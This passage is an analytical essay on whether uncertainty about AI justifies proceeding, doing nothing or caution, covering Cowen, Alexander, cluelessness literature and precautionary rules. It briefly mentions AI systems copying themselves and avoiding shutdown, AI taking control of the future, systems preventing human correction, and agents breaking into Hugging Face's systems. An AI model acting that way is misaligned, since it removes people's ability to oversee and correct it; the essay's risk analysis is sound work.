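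The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 that would shift their views the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The two groups mostly agreed about the next few years but differed about the decades after that. Their views were closer again over a thousand years, for which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, to a broader set of severe harms from AI. The participants gave these opinions before most of today's AI agents existed, so they might answer differently now.

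Disagreement on this scale doesn't show that the future of AI is unpredictable. In the 1890s Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, while many geologists, working from the rocks, thought it was at least 100 million. The question was still answerable, and radioactive dating later put the age at about 4.5 billion years, far outside the range the two camps were arguing about. A policymaker who assumes that the truth about AI must lie between the views of the laboratories and the sceptics could make a similar mistake.

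When forecasters disagree, anyone who can't tell which of them is right faces a wide range of possibilities. Suppose a minister equally trusts three forecasters, each sure of a different date to within two years: 2028, 2032 and 2050. None of them finds AI unpredictable, but the minister has to plan for a spread of more than two decades. Events can narrow that spread. If OpenAI still has no automated researcher in 2029, or if American growth passes 5 per cent a year and stays there, some forecasters will have to give up their models. In a singularity of Vinge's kind, all the models would keep failing, even after people corrected them.

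## The argument that since no one can foresee the outcome, we should go ahead

The best-known attempt to get from "no one can know" to "go ahead" is Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote it in March of that year, the month in which OpenAI released GPT-4. He thinks most living Americans have spent their lives "outside of history", physically safe and untouched by radical technological change, and that AI is about to end this. His argument has six premises:

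1. Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow, and nobody today can predict the medium-term or long-term effects of AI.
2. Every specific scenario, including human extinction, is therefore unlikely. Cowen calls this attitude "radical agnosticism".
3. Stories of destruction are easier to tell than stories of how a society adjusts, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate talk themselves into pessimism.
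4. The long calm is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so nobody can choose to keep it.
5. If Americans hold back, China will carry on, and no international agreement is realistic.
6. AI will bring immense benefits, including help against other threats to humanity and a longer period of American leadership.

So, he concludes, "we should take the plunge."

Cowen supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, though critics often leave this out. He has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. Paying now to make a bad outcome less likely is caution in the sense used here, so he is arguing against a halt or a slowdown rather than caution in general.

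Premises 1 to 3 are about how likely a catastrophe is. Premises 4 to 6 are about what happens if people hold back, and they would still matter if a catastrophe were quite likely. The Free Press reprinted Cowen (2023) that May and introduced it as an argument that AI "cannot and will not be stopped", which leaves out the first three premises, the ones most of Cowen's critics attacked.

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

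Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He complained that for years people had similarly assumed that advanced AI must be far off because no one knew when it would arrive. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33 per cent. He couldn't find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three reconstructions.

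One version of the argument relies on base rates: since hardly anything ever threatens to wipe out humanity, we should think extinction very unlikely until someone produces strong evidence for it. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, uses aliens to argue the opposite. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Yascha Mounk that he ranks extinction by AI with the possibility that "aliens might land tomorrow", which nobody worries about. The risk from aliens is the chance that a ship comes multiplied by the chance that it kills us if it does. Kaplan's figure is low because nobody has seen a ship. Alexander's ship is already in view, so only the second chance remains, and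 there are no past cases from which to estimate it. Kaplan has at times argued that something like AGI may already exist. If so, he can't rely on its arrival being unlikely and needs to show that it is harmless.

Another reading of Cowen's argument is that we should treat an unproven danger as having zero probability. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though there was also no evidence that it didn't. One reader of Astral Codex Ten called this move "null hypothesis football", because each side makes its own view the default and demands proof from the other. The reasoning is mistaken, but Cowen probably doesn't rely on it, since he wouldn't pay for alignment research if he thought the chance of trouble was zero.

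### One future in a hundred

The third reconstruction comes closest to Cowen's words. He calls extinction a distant possibility, "just like every other future" someone might imagine. If extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, its probability seems to be 1 per cent.

Alexander objects that the items on such a list need not be equally specific or equally likely. The same futures, grouped differently, give very different answers:

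| How someone lists the futures | Fatal ones | All | Chance of extinction, if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred stories, one of which is "AI kills everyone" | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| The same list, with the fatal story split into 20 ways of dying | 20 | 119 | 17% |
| People keep control; AI takes control and protects people; AI takes control and kills them | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Humanity survives; humanity dies out | 1 | 2 | 50% |

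The facts about AI are the same in every row. John Maynard Keynes discussed this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he coined the name "principle of indifference" for the rule that possibilities are equally likely if we know no reason to prefer one. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance that it is red, because it is either red or not red. The same reasoning gives 50 per cent to black and 50 per cent to blue, so the three chances add up to 150 per cent.

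Alexander ends with a similar rule, that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should assign it a probability of 50 per cent. But someone could be totally uncertain about each of three statements: AI will kill everyone, it will make everyone rich, and it will change very little. At most one of these can be true, so they can't all have a probability of 50 per cent. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't justify 50 per cent any more than it justifies 1 per cent. Alexander is right that Cowen needs an argument for "distant", but Alexander also needs one for his own 33 per cent.

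Cowen is also right that every specific scenario is unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet the chance that the top card is a heart is one in four, because so many orders have a heart on top. Extinction likewise covers many scenarios, so its total probability may not be small even if each scenario is unlikely.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz based his reply to Cowen on this point. He thinks that systems that are smarter and faster than people and can copy themselves would probably take control of the future, whatever route they took, since control helps with almost any goal. This is like expecting to lose to Deep Blue without knowing which moves it will make. He also argues that if we really knew nothing, we should expect the worst, because most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value. That repeats the mistake with the hundred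 futures. Engineers train systems on human writing and discard many that behave badly, rather than picking an arrangement of matter at random, so the share of valueless arrangements is very weak evidence about what they will build.

### Long chains of argument

Cowen mocks the "nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories", and he has a point. If each of nine steps is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all nine hold is only about 13 per cent. David Hume gave similar advice about business and politics in "Of Commerce", warning against too long a chain of consequences because "Something is sure to happen" that upsets the reasoning. Hume also held that people learn what causes what only from experience, and nobody has experience of a machine more intelligent than every human.

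An empiricist can defend Cowen on these grounds, but the defence doesn't favour optimists. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of disaster because of a long argument should become less sure, and so should someone who is 99.9 per cent sure of safety, since nobody has experience of that outcome either. The 13 per cent figure is also the probability of only one chain, and several chains could lead to the same outcome.

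There is a little evidence on premise 3, which is a claim about psychology. Cowen writes that the longer you talk about such futures, "the more pessimistic you will become." In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried participants became slightly less pessimistic during the discussion. But the group was small, and half of its members were sceptics who argued back. Cowen may still be right about people who discuss the subject only with those who agree with them.

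### Which past cases count

Alexander gives two base rates for the risk that AI kills humanity. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed humanity, so the rate is about 0 per cent. But a more intelligent human species has appeared about a dozen times, and he says it wiped out its predecessor each time, so the rate is about 100 per cent. Writers on AI risk call this exchange "reference class tennis".

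Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. After n successes and no failures, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next case will fail as 1/(n + 2). For a hundred harmless inventions that is about 1 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is an average loss of 80 million. So even the more reassuring set of cases doesn't make the danger negligible. The other set overstates the danger. Human species overlapped for long periods, and many people alive today carry Neanderthal genes. Another Astral Codex Ten reader pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but couldn't get rid of them. Also, no earlier species designed its successor.

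People choose between these comparisons according to what they think AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor group it with electricity, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". Mowshowitz thinks that past inventions extended what people could do, while advanced AI would act for itself. We can partly test that disagreement by watching what AI agents do when nobody is directing them, but not by counting inventions.

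### What happened after printing and fire

Cowen's history is partly wrong. In 1487, thirty years before Martin Luther's protest, Pope Innocent VIII ordered printers to submit their books to the Church for approval because he feared, correctly, that the press would spread heresy. In 1896 the chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. Later estimates are lower, and he thought people would take far longer to burn that much coal than they have. Some people saw the general direction early enough to act on it, though the details and the pace surprised everyone.

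Cowen says that anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", even with the religious wars that followed. But that is the judgement of the winners' descendants. The Thirty Years' War killed millions of people, who never benefited from later inventions such as the steam engine. It is also too early to judge Cowen's other example, fossil fuels, conclusively, because the warming they cause continues.

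*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* takes the historical argument further than Cowen does. It argues that pausing AI now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. It accepts that technology has ended whole worlds before, as when farming peoples wiped out hunter-gatherer cultures, whose way of life was everything that mattered to them. It concludes that we should make the same trade, because digital minds would carry on after us. Readers who don't regard such minds as their heirs will find this a good reason to worry. The hunter-gatherer example also changes the base rate, since the number of inventions that ended the world is zero only if "the world" means the whole species.

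The record of past inventions is also skewed by a selection effect. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so every civilisation that looks back will find that it survived all its inventions. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu recalls Bertrand Russell's chicken, which trusts the farmer because he has been kind every morning, until the day he wrings its neck. The record of smaller disasters is better evidence, because they leave survivors and we would know if new technology had often killed half of humanity.

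People survived the damage from fire and printing because it stayed limited for long enough to learn from. After the Great Fire of 1666, Londoners rebuilt in brick. In 1974, chemists found that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, and the layer is slowly recovering. People fixed these problems without giving up fire or refrigeration, but they could do so only because they were still alive and in charge after the first mistakes. The historical record is therefore a fairly good argument for going ahead with AI systems whose worst failures we could survive. Mowshowitz agrees about those systems, and considered the direct risks of GPT-4 acceptable. But the record is little evidence about a system that could prevent people from correcting it.

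Cowen appeals to "your inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" against the pessimists. Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people, so the benefits of freedom are hard to see in advance. A regulator can list the accidents that a ban would prevent but not the discoveries it would also prevent, so judging case by case leads to too many bans. This seems the best argument from unpredictability for Cowen's side, but the regulator's list also omits the accidents nobody has thought of. Neither Hayek nor Karl Popper gives much support to plunging ahead. Hayek trusted markets because they correct errors, since a firm that guesses wrong loses money and others take its place. Popper, in the same book in which he denied that anyone can predict history, recommended small reforms whose mistakes people could notice and undo.

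### If holding back is not safe either

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the old stability is ending anyway and rivals will build AI if Americans don't. Alexander quotes Cowen on ignorance and on taking the plunge, and he shows that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but he doesn't address this stronger argument.

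The argument that America should go ahead because others will build AI anyway doesn't require the risk to be low. On safety grounds alone, America should go ahead whenever catastrophe is less likely that way than if it holds back, even if both risks are terrible. Mowshowitz considers a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe if America goes ahead and 75 per cent if it holds back, figures he doesn't endorse, and allows that America might then have to go ahead with a heavy heart. He insists only that people should admit to the 50 per cent, instead of calling it undefined and treating it as nearly zero.

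However, this version doesn't use radical agnosticism and fits poorly with it. Someone who can foresee nothing can't know that p is smaller than q. Cowen has to predict that China will carry on, that a Chinese system would be worse and that longer American leadership would do good. He also expects the good from AI to "considerably outweigh the bad". These are forecasts about the medium term, which nobody can make if premise 1 is true.

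The argument also offers only two options. It may be impossible to keep the world of 2022, but people can still choose how fast to leave it and what to check first. Mowshowitz replies to the plane analogy that if everyone must fly eventually, we should work on aircraft safety before boarding. A leading country can use part of its lead for testing and still arrive first, though how rivals change the value of waiting needs a separate calculation. So premises 4 to 6, if true, count against a unilateral American halt, but not against isolated test networks or outside evaluators. Cowen's grants for alignment research suggest that he would agree.

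The premise about rivals has also become less certain. Basu describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. This explains why rivals carry on but gives no reason to welcome the result, and an adviser in Beijing could use the same premise to argue for going faster. Basu wants the United States to seek an agreement with China, and sees no reason to go at full speed even without one. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while nobody else had them, which is a fair warning against assuming that American dominance is safe. But the nuclear restraint that followed relied on fear of retaliation, and it isn't clear what would have the same effect in AI.

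In 2023 Cowen thought that no international cooperation was on offer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan 2026) reports that by September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI was writing that "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" until companies share safety standards. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. That summer the newsletter Faster, Please! expressed doubt that a deliberate slowdown would happen, citing political polarisation, competition with China and the poor record of social media regulation. Hoping for a slowdown is easy, and Pachocki doesn't speak for Chinese laboratories, but some of the people Cowen expected to race are now asking for help to stop.

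### What Cowen has said since

Later in 2023, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen passed on a summary of his case that added the political objection that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain. This is a better reason for regulators to hold back than the printing press comparison, because states often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends.

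Cowen has since made more specific forecasts. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) appeals to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a growing share of the economy. A string quartet needs as many players as in 1800, so concerts become expensive relative to factory goods. Much of American output already comes from government and other sluggish sectors, and Cowen doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. In a May 2025 essay in The Free Press, he and Avital Balwit, who works at Anthropic, expected AI to bring great prosperity, but also a crisis over what human beings are for once they are no longer the most capable minds.

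Friedman's *No One Knows What the Future of AI Holds* summarises a 2026 interview in which Cowen said the biggest risk was evil people using AI, and compared managing AI to training dogs or horses. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote, posted that June, which estimated that AI would raise annual growth from 2 to only about 2.5 per cent because people remain the bottleneck. In August, when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, Cowen answered "Not much." He thinks a crash could bankrupt large AI companies without ending progress.

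These forecasts retain little of Cowen's radical agnosticism of 2023, and they weaken his case for hurry. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, starting a year later would leave the economy about half a per cent smaller. That is a lot of money, but a small price for even a modest cut in the risk of extinction. Cowen could reply that growth isn't the only benefit, since he also regards AI as "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. He could also reply that slow adoption gives people time to fix mistakes. That is true in hospitals and schools, but human bottlenecks did nothing to slow the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

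Cowen has most recently questioned whether people who fear AI are sincere. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he says they should spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay when share prices fall far enough, because most catastrophes would make share prices fall well before they killed everyone. He suspects that few of them do so because, deep down, they think it "really won't be that bad". He was answering the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI most likely to enrich the economy enormously but sees some chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be useless in the second. The journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to buy, including shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that this advice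 paid off well.

Cowen's test works on someone who expects a slow and visible disaster, but not on Chivers. A put that costs $100 and pays $3,000 if shares halve within a year breaks even when the chance of that fall is one in 30, or 3.3 per cent. A worrier might estimate the chance of an ordinary crash that size at 2 per cent, and the chance that AI kills everyone at 1 per cent a year, or almost 10 per cent over a decade. If half of those catastrophes began with such a crash, the put would have a 2.5 per cent chance of paying. The worrier could be badly frightened and still be right not to buy it.

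## Whether unforeseeable consequences leave no reason to act

Cowen concluded from "no one can know" that we should go ahead, but the same premise can lead to doing nothing. Most of the effects of any act lie in the far future. If these effects are much larger than the foreseeable ones, and nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad, it seems that nobody can call any act better than another. Philosophers call this cluelessness. A legislator who accepted the argument would have no reason to vote for a law on AI safety, because for all anyone knows the law will have done more harm than good by 2500.

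### Lenman's bandit

The philosopher James Lenman gave the argument its best-known form in "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000). Shiller quotes Lenman's central story in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In southern Germany around 100 BC, a bandit named Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's moment of compassion leads to the deaths of millions.

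About a hundred generations separate Angie from Hitler, and the number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, so his tree has about 2^100 places in her generation. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must appear in it many times. Shiller concludes that, like Angie, most people of that era who have any twentieth-century descendants are ancestors of Hitler. By the same reasoning, they are also ancestors of many people who fought him.

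The effects of small acts spread in the same way. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of helping the old lady.

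Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) lay out his reasoning. The Holocaust had an enormous effect on who was born afterwards, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we can tell, so consequentialism is false. Someone who uses Lenman's premises to defend doing nothing has to keep consequentialism and give up the knowledge that some acts are wrong, which is much less reasonable than rejecting the theory.

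### When the unknown effects are symmetrical

Some philosophers have hoped that an act's effects fade over time. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on an act tends to grow with each generation. Good and bad unforeseen effects won't cancel out either. If an act has 10,000 unforeseen effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will be about 80 units from zero on average. With a million such effects, it will be about 800.

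But nobody knows whether the unforeseeable consequences will be good or bad. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is equally plausible that failing to help her would. Greaves concludes that the two possibilities deserve equal probabilities, so they make no difference to the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

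Suppose an act has a known gain of 10 and a further effect of +1,000 with probability p, and otherwise −1,000. Its expected value is

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990

At p = 0.5 this is 10, so the act is worth doing even though it is certain to turn out far better or far worse than doing nothing.

This relies on the principle of indifference, which gave absurd answers about the colour of a book. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but argues that some restricted version must be true, because people need one to interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between harmless and serious cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Dorsey (2012), however, argues in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists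 no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a world outside their minds.

Shiller thinks the effects of routine acts may fade if some events are genuinely a matter of chance. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a pack and then shuffle well, you haven't changed the odds of drawing any card. Likewise, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's birth more likely without making the birth of someone just like him more likely. The argument fails if the universe is deterministic. It also covers only routine acts, and not a law on how companies test AI, which is meant to change broad trends.

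### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves takes more seriously another kind of case, which she calls complex cluelessness. There are reasons to think one act will tend to have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Its evaluators count how many young children's deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

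Choices about AI are mostly of this kind. Compulsory outside testing might prevent a disaster or give the lead to a less careful laboratory. Vinge ran into the problem when he looked for a way to nudge the singularity in a better direction. He recommended more work on tools that amplify human intelligence and had hoped to find that this was clearly safer than building independent machines, but he ended up unsure. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and people have evolved to treat competition as deadly, whereas a machine designed from scratch might be more benign.

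In such a case, nobody can show that p is 0.5 rather than 0.45 or 0.55. If the evidence allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value of the act ranges from −190 to +210, and it is negative whenever p is below 0.495. Greaves considers three rules for people who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

| Rule | What it permits | Acting | Not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Any option, unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range | Permitted | Permitted |
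| Restrictive | Only an option that no alternative beats at any probability in the range | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Supervaluational | Clearly permits what is best at every probability, clearly forbids what is best at none, and leaves the rest open | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The liberal rule, also known as maximality, is the most common. All three treat acting and not acting alike, so none of them gives inaction a special standing. (Other rules do pick one option from a range, for instance by looking at the worst case.)

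Not acting always scores 0 while acting could score −190, but this doesn't show that not acting is safer. The 0 comes only from using not acting as the starting point. If we measure from acting instead, acting always scores 0 and not acting scores anything from −210 to +190.

Andreas Mogensen applied maximality to charity in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). He argued that, once we take long-run effects into account, we are not required to prefer the bednet charity to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. This gives donors more freedom than they expected, but it doesn't give them a reason to keep the money. Greaves observes that many people keep it, or give less than they otherwise would, because they feel clueless. They seem to treat keeping the money as neutral, although that has long-run effects too.

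Some people reject ranges of probabilities altogether. A commenter on the forum post *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* says there are strong arguments for sharp probabilities. Using a single probability does give an answer, but a small change in that probability can reverse it. The act is worth 10 at p = 0.5 but −30 at p = 0.48. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, argues that standard decision theory can't handle the problem even without ranges.

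The philosopher Adam Elga's 2010 argument for sharp probabilities also shows why refusing a bet isn't always safe. Suppose one bet loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and a second bet reverses those payoffs. If the claim's probability could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet might have a negative expected value, so the liberal rule permits refusing each one. But taking both bets guarantees a $5 gain, which a person who refuses both gives up.

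Greaves also points out that complex cluelessness is everywhere. Governments face it when they consider a war or a tax rise, and individuals face it when they choose a job, decide whether to have children or think about giving up caffeine. We would think something was wrong with a person who could never decide because of it. She concludes that either would-be donors give the feeling of cluelessness too much weight, or her account has missed what causes that feeling.

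### Large effects and lasting ones

In *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism*, Cowen (2006) imagines a terrorist about to set off a nuclear bomb in Manhattan. Hardly anyone would hesitate to stop the bomber, even though doing so will change who is born and one of those people might be another Hitler. Cowen contrasts this with a case of Lenman's, in which commanders planning D-Day must choose between two beaches. They have no idea which landing is more likely to defeat Hitler, but they know that a dog will break its leg at one of them. Lenman thinks the dog gives them an extremely weak reason to choose the other beach. When Cowen replaces the dog with a hundred civilians, the reason no longer seems weak.

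Cowen explains the difference with music. If we judge Beethoven and Mozart roughly equal, finding one more two-minute piano piece by Beethoven won't show that he was better, but finding fifty symphonies as good as his Fifth probably would. Uncertainty about the future should therefore make us discount small benefits, while large ones still count. Likewise, in the worked example with p between 0.4 and 0.6, a known gain of more than 200 would make acting better throughout the range.

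In another of Cowen's cases, beach A is better if there is a windstorm, which is unlikely, and otherwise nobody knows which beach is better. Cowen says the commanders should choose A, but this assumes that everything else is evenly balanced. A 1 per cent chance of a storm that makes A better by 1,000 is worth 10, the same as the known gain in the example. A gain of 10 is enough to decide the choice when p = 0.5, but not when p could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

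He also argues that the world might end soon, perhaps because of an asteroid, in which case only the near-term effects would matter. If everything else is incalculable, he says, we should base the choice on that possibility. But this treats an incalculable effect as if it were zero. In the example, acting is better throughout the range only if the chance of an early end exceeds 95 per cent.

Preventing human extinction is clearly a big event in Cowen's sense. But he also said in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018) that sustained economic growth is the one thing we can say is much better to have than to lack over time. AI may bring both growth and danger, so we can conclude from his principle that the choice matters, but not what to choose. In his 2006 paper, Cowen is modest about which means will work, and compares holding a political view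 to betting on a slightly crooked roulette wheel, where the best number still usually loses. That is a good reason to watch the results of whatever we choose and be ready to change course.

How long an effect lasts matters as much as its size. In "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023), Christian Tarsney models the possibility that later events will cancel the difference an act makes. Suppose a measure has one chance in a thousand of making the world better by 100 units a year. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the improvement is cancelled, it lasts ten years on average, and the measure's expected value is 1 unit. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the improvement lasts a thousand years on average, and the expected value is 100 units. A certain gain of 10 units would therefore be worth more than the measure in the first case and less in the second.

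So near-term effects may outweigh long-term ones for many ordinary policies. This is less likely where extinction is at stake, because hardly anything could reverse it. Tarsney's model also assumes that we know which state of the world is better and whether a policy makes that state more or less likely, which we don't know in cases of complex cluelessness.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Giving a range for p is still possible only if people can list the possible effects. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that they often can't, a problem he calls unawareness. Some possible consequences have never occurred to anyone, and people think of others only in vague terms such as "AI goes well". When engineers chose new refrigerator gases in 1928 because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable, nobody could have given a probability that they would damage the ozone layer. If the strongest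 form of Vinge's claim is true, everyone making decisions about AI is in that position.

One reply is that the unimagined effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni doubts this because the effects people have thought of may not be a fair sample of all the effects. A better reply, suggested by Cowen's paper, is that ignorance has degrees. Someone may have "no idea" about either their next birthday present or life on other planets, but they know far more about the present. An AI company likewise knows more about what its model will do in next month's security test than about the model's effects in 2100.

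DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone's welfare can't rank our options, so it can't rank doing nothing highest either. Refusing the new gases in 1928 would have meant keeping the poisonous ones, which had already killed people in their homes.

### What could break the tie

If we can't tell which action has better effects in the far future, we might choose by near-term effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes point out that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives may also be at stake. That is surely right, but anyone who chooses this way has to say where the near term ends. Suppose an AI system earns a lot of money this year and helps someone carry out an attack in three years. Releasing it looks good if we count only the first year's effects, but may look terrible if we count the first five years'.

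Another possible tie-breaker is to prefer whatever is easier to undo, since people may know more later. Vinge recommended his proposals partly because they "may give us more options". But this assumes that people will use those options well. According to another comment in the same forum discussion, anyone who accumulates resources indefinitely probably becomes a target for groups with military and political power. The assumption is safer over short periods. A company that delays a release for a month so that testers can finish will almost certainly know more afterward, though what it learns may not be worth the delay.

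Duties don't depend on long-run effects. A company that has promised outside evaluators access to its models has a reason to provide it, and OpenAI had a reason to keep its models out of Hugging Face's systems. According to Cowen, Lenman himself favours moral theories that focus on people's character and the quality of their will.

The common view that causing harm is worse than failing to bring about an equal benefit does seem to favour doing nothing. If harm counts double, even at p = 0.5 the act in the example scores 10 + 500 − 1,000, or −490. By that standard people shouldn't drive to the supermarket, because the trip will change who is born and some of those people will be murderers. The argument probably goes wrong by blaming the driver for what other people freely choose to do centuries later. But even if it were sound, it wouldn't support leaving AI development on its current course,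 because training a model is an act, and a duty to do as little as possible would require the laboratories to stop.

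## The argument that an unknown danger calls for caution

Many people think that if nobody can tell what a powerful new technology will do, its makers should be careful. In law and environmental policy, this idea is called the precautionary principle. It covers a family of rules, some much stricter than others.

### From Rio to Wingspread

Governments agreed on the best-known mild version of this argument at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. They can still reject a measure because it costs too much.

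In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread in Wisconsin and went further than the Rio version. Their *Wingspread Statement* covers any activity that "raises threats of harm", serious or not, and calls for precautions even where science has not fully established cause and effect. It creates a duty to act on a suspected harm, whereas the Rio version only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The group also wanted decision-makers to consider "no action" as an alternative. In environmental reviews that usually means abandoning the project, so for AI it would mean not training the model.

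The Wingspread group also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The World Charter for Nature, an older United Nations text from 1982, is stricter. Under it, activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood" (quoted in Sunstein 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). Nobody fully understands the potential effects of a new AI model, but the same was true of printing.

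Drug regulation is an example of such a burden. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in countries that had already allowed it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of a disaster is 0.1 per cent, and evaluators can say only that a new AI agent has between a 0.01 and a 2 per cent chance of causing one. The company can release the agent if objectors have to prove that the risk is too high, but not if the company has to prove that it is low enough, because neither side can prove its case.

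| Version | When it applies | What it asks for | Applied to a new AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible damage is possible | No delaying of affordable measures because of doubt | A government can require outside tests before anyone has proved the model dangerous |
| Wingspread, on measures | Any threat of harm | Some precaution | The developer has to do something, such as limit who can use the model |
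| Burden on the developer | Safety is in doubt | A halt until the developer shows that the activity is safe | No release, and perhaps no training, until then |

People applied both ends of this range to AI in 2025. California's SB 53 is close to the Rio version. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, although nobody has proved that a catastrophe is coming. In October, a public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and strong public support. This puts a heavy burden of proof on developers, since scientists seldom reach consensus on the safety of a machine that nobody has built.

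Ranking the versions by strength is only a rough guide, because a rule can apply to very few cases and require a great deal in each, or apply to many and require little. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) uses examples from navigation to argue that precautions can't be placed on a single scale of strength.

### Taking a risk of ruin again and again

One of the strongest arguments for a strict rule comes from the mathematics of gambling. A gambler can win back a partial loss but not a total one, which leaves nothing to bet. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, apply this to whole societies. If humanity runs a 1 per cent risk of irreversible ruin every year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With a yearly risk of one in ten thousand, the chance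 of survival falls to the same level after ten thousand years.

A high average outcome can hide a large risk of losing everything. Suppose a technology makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying everything. After a century, the economy is on average about 5,000 times larger, compared with seven times larger at a safe 2 per cent growth. But in 63 per cent of cases there is no economy left. The average is high only because the economy has grown almost 14,000-fold in the other 37 per cent.

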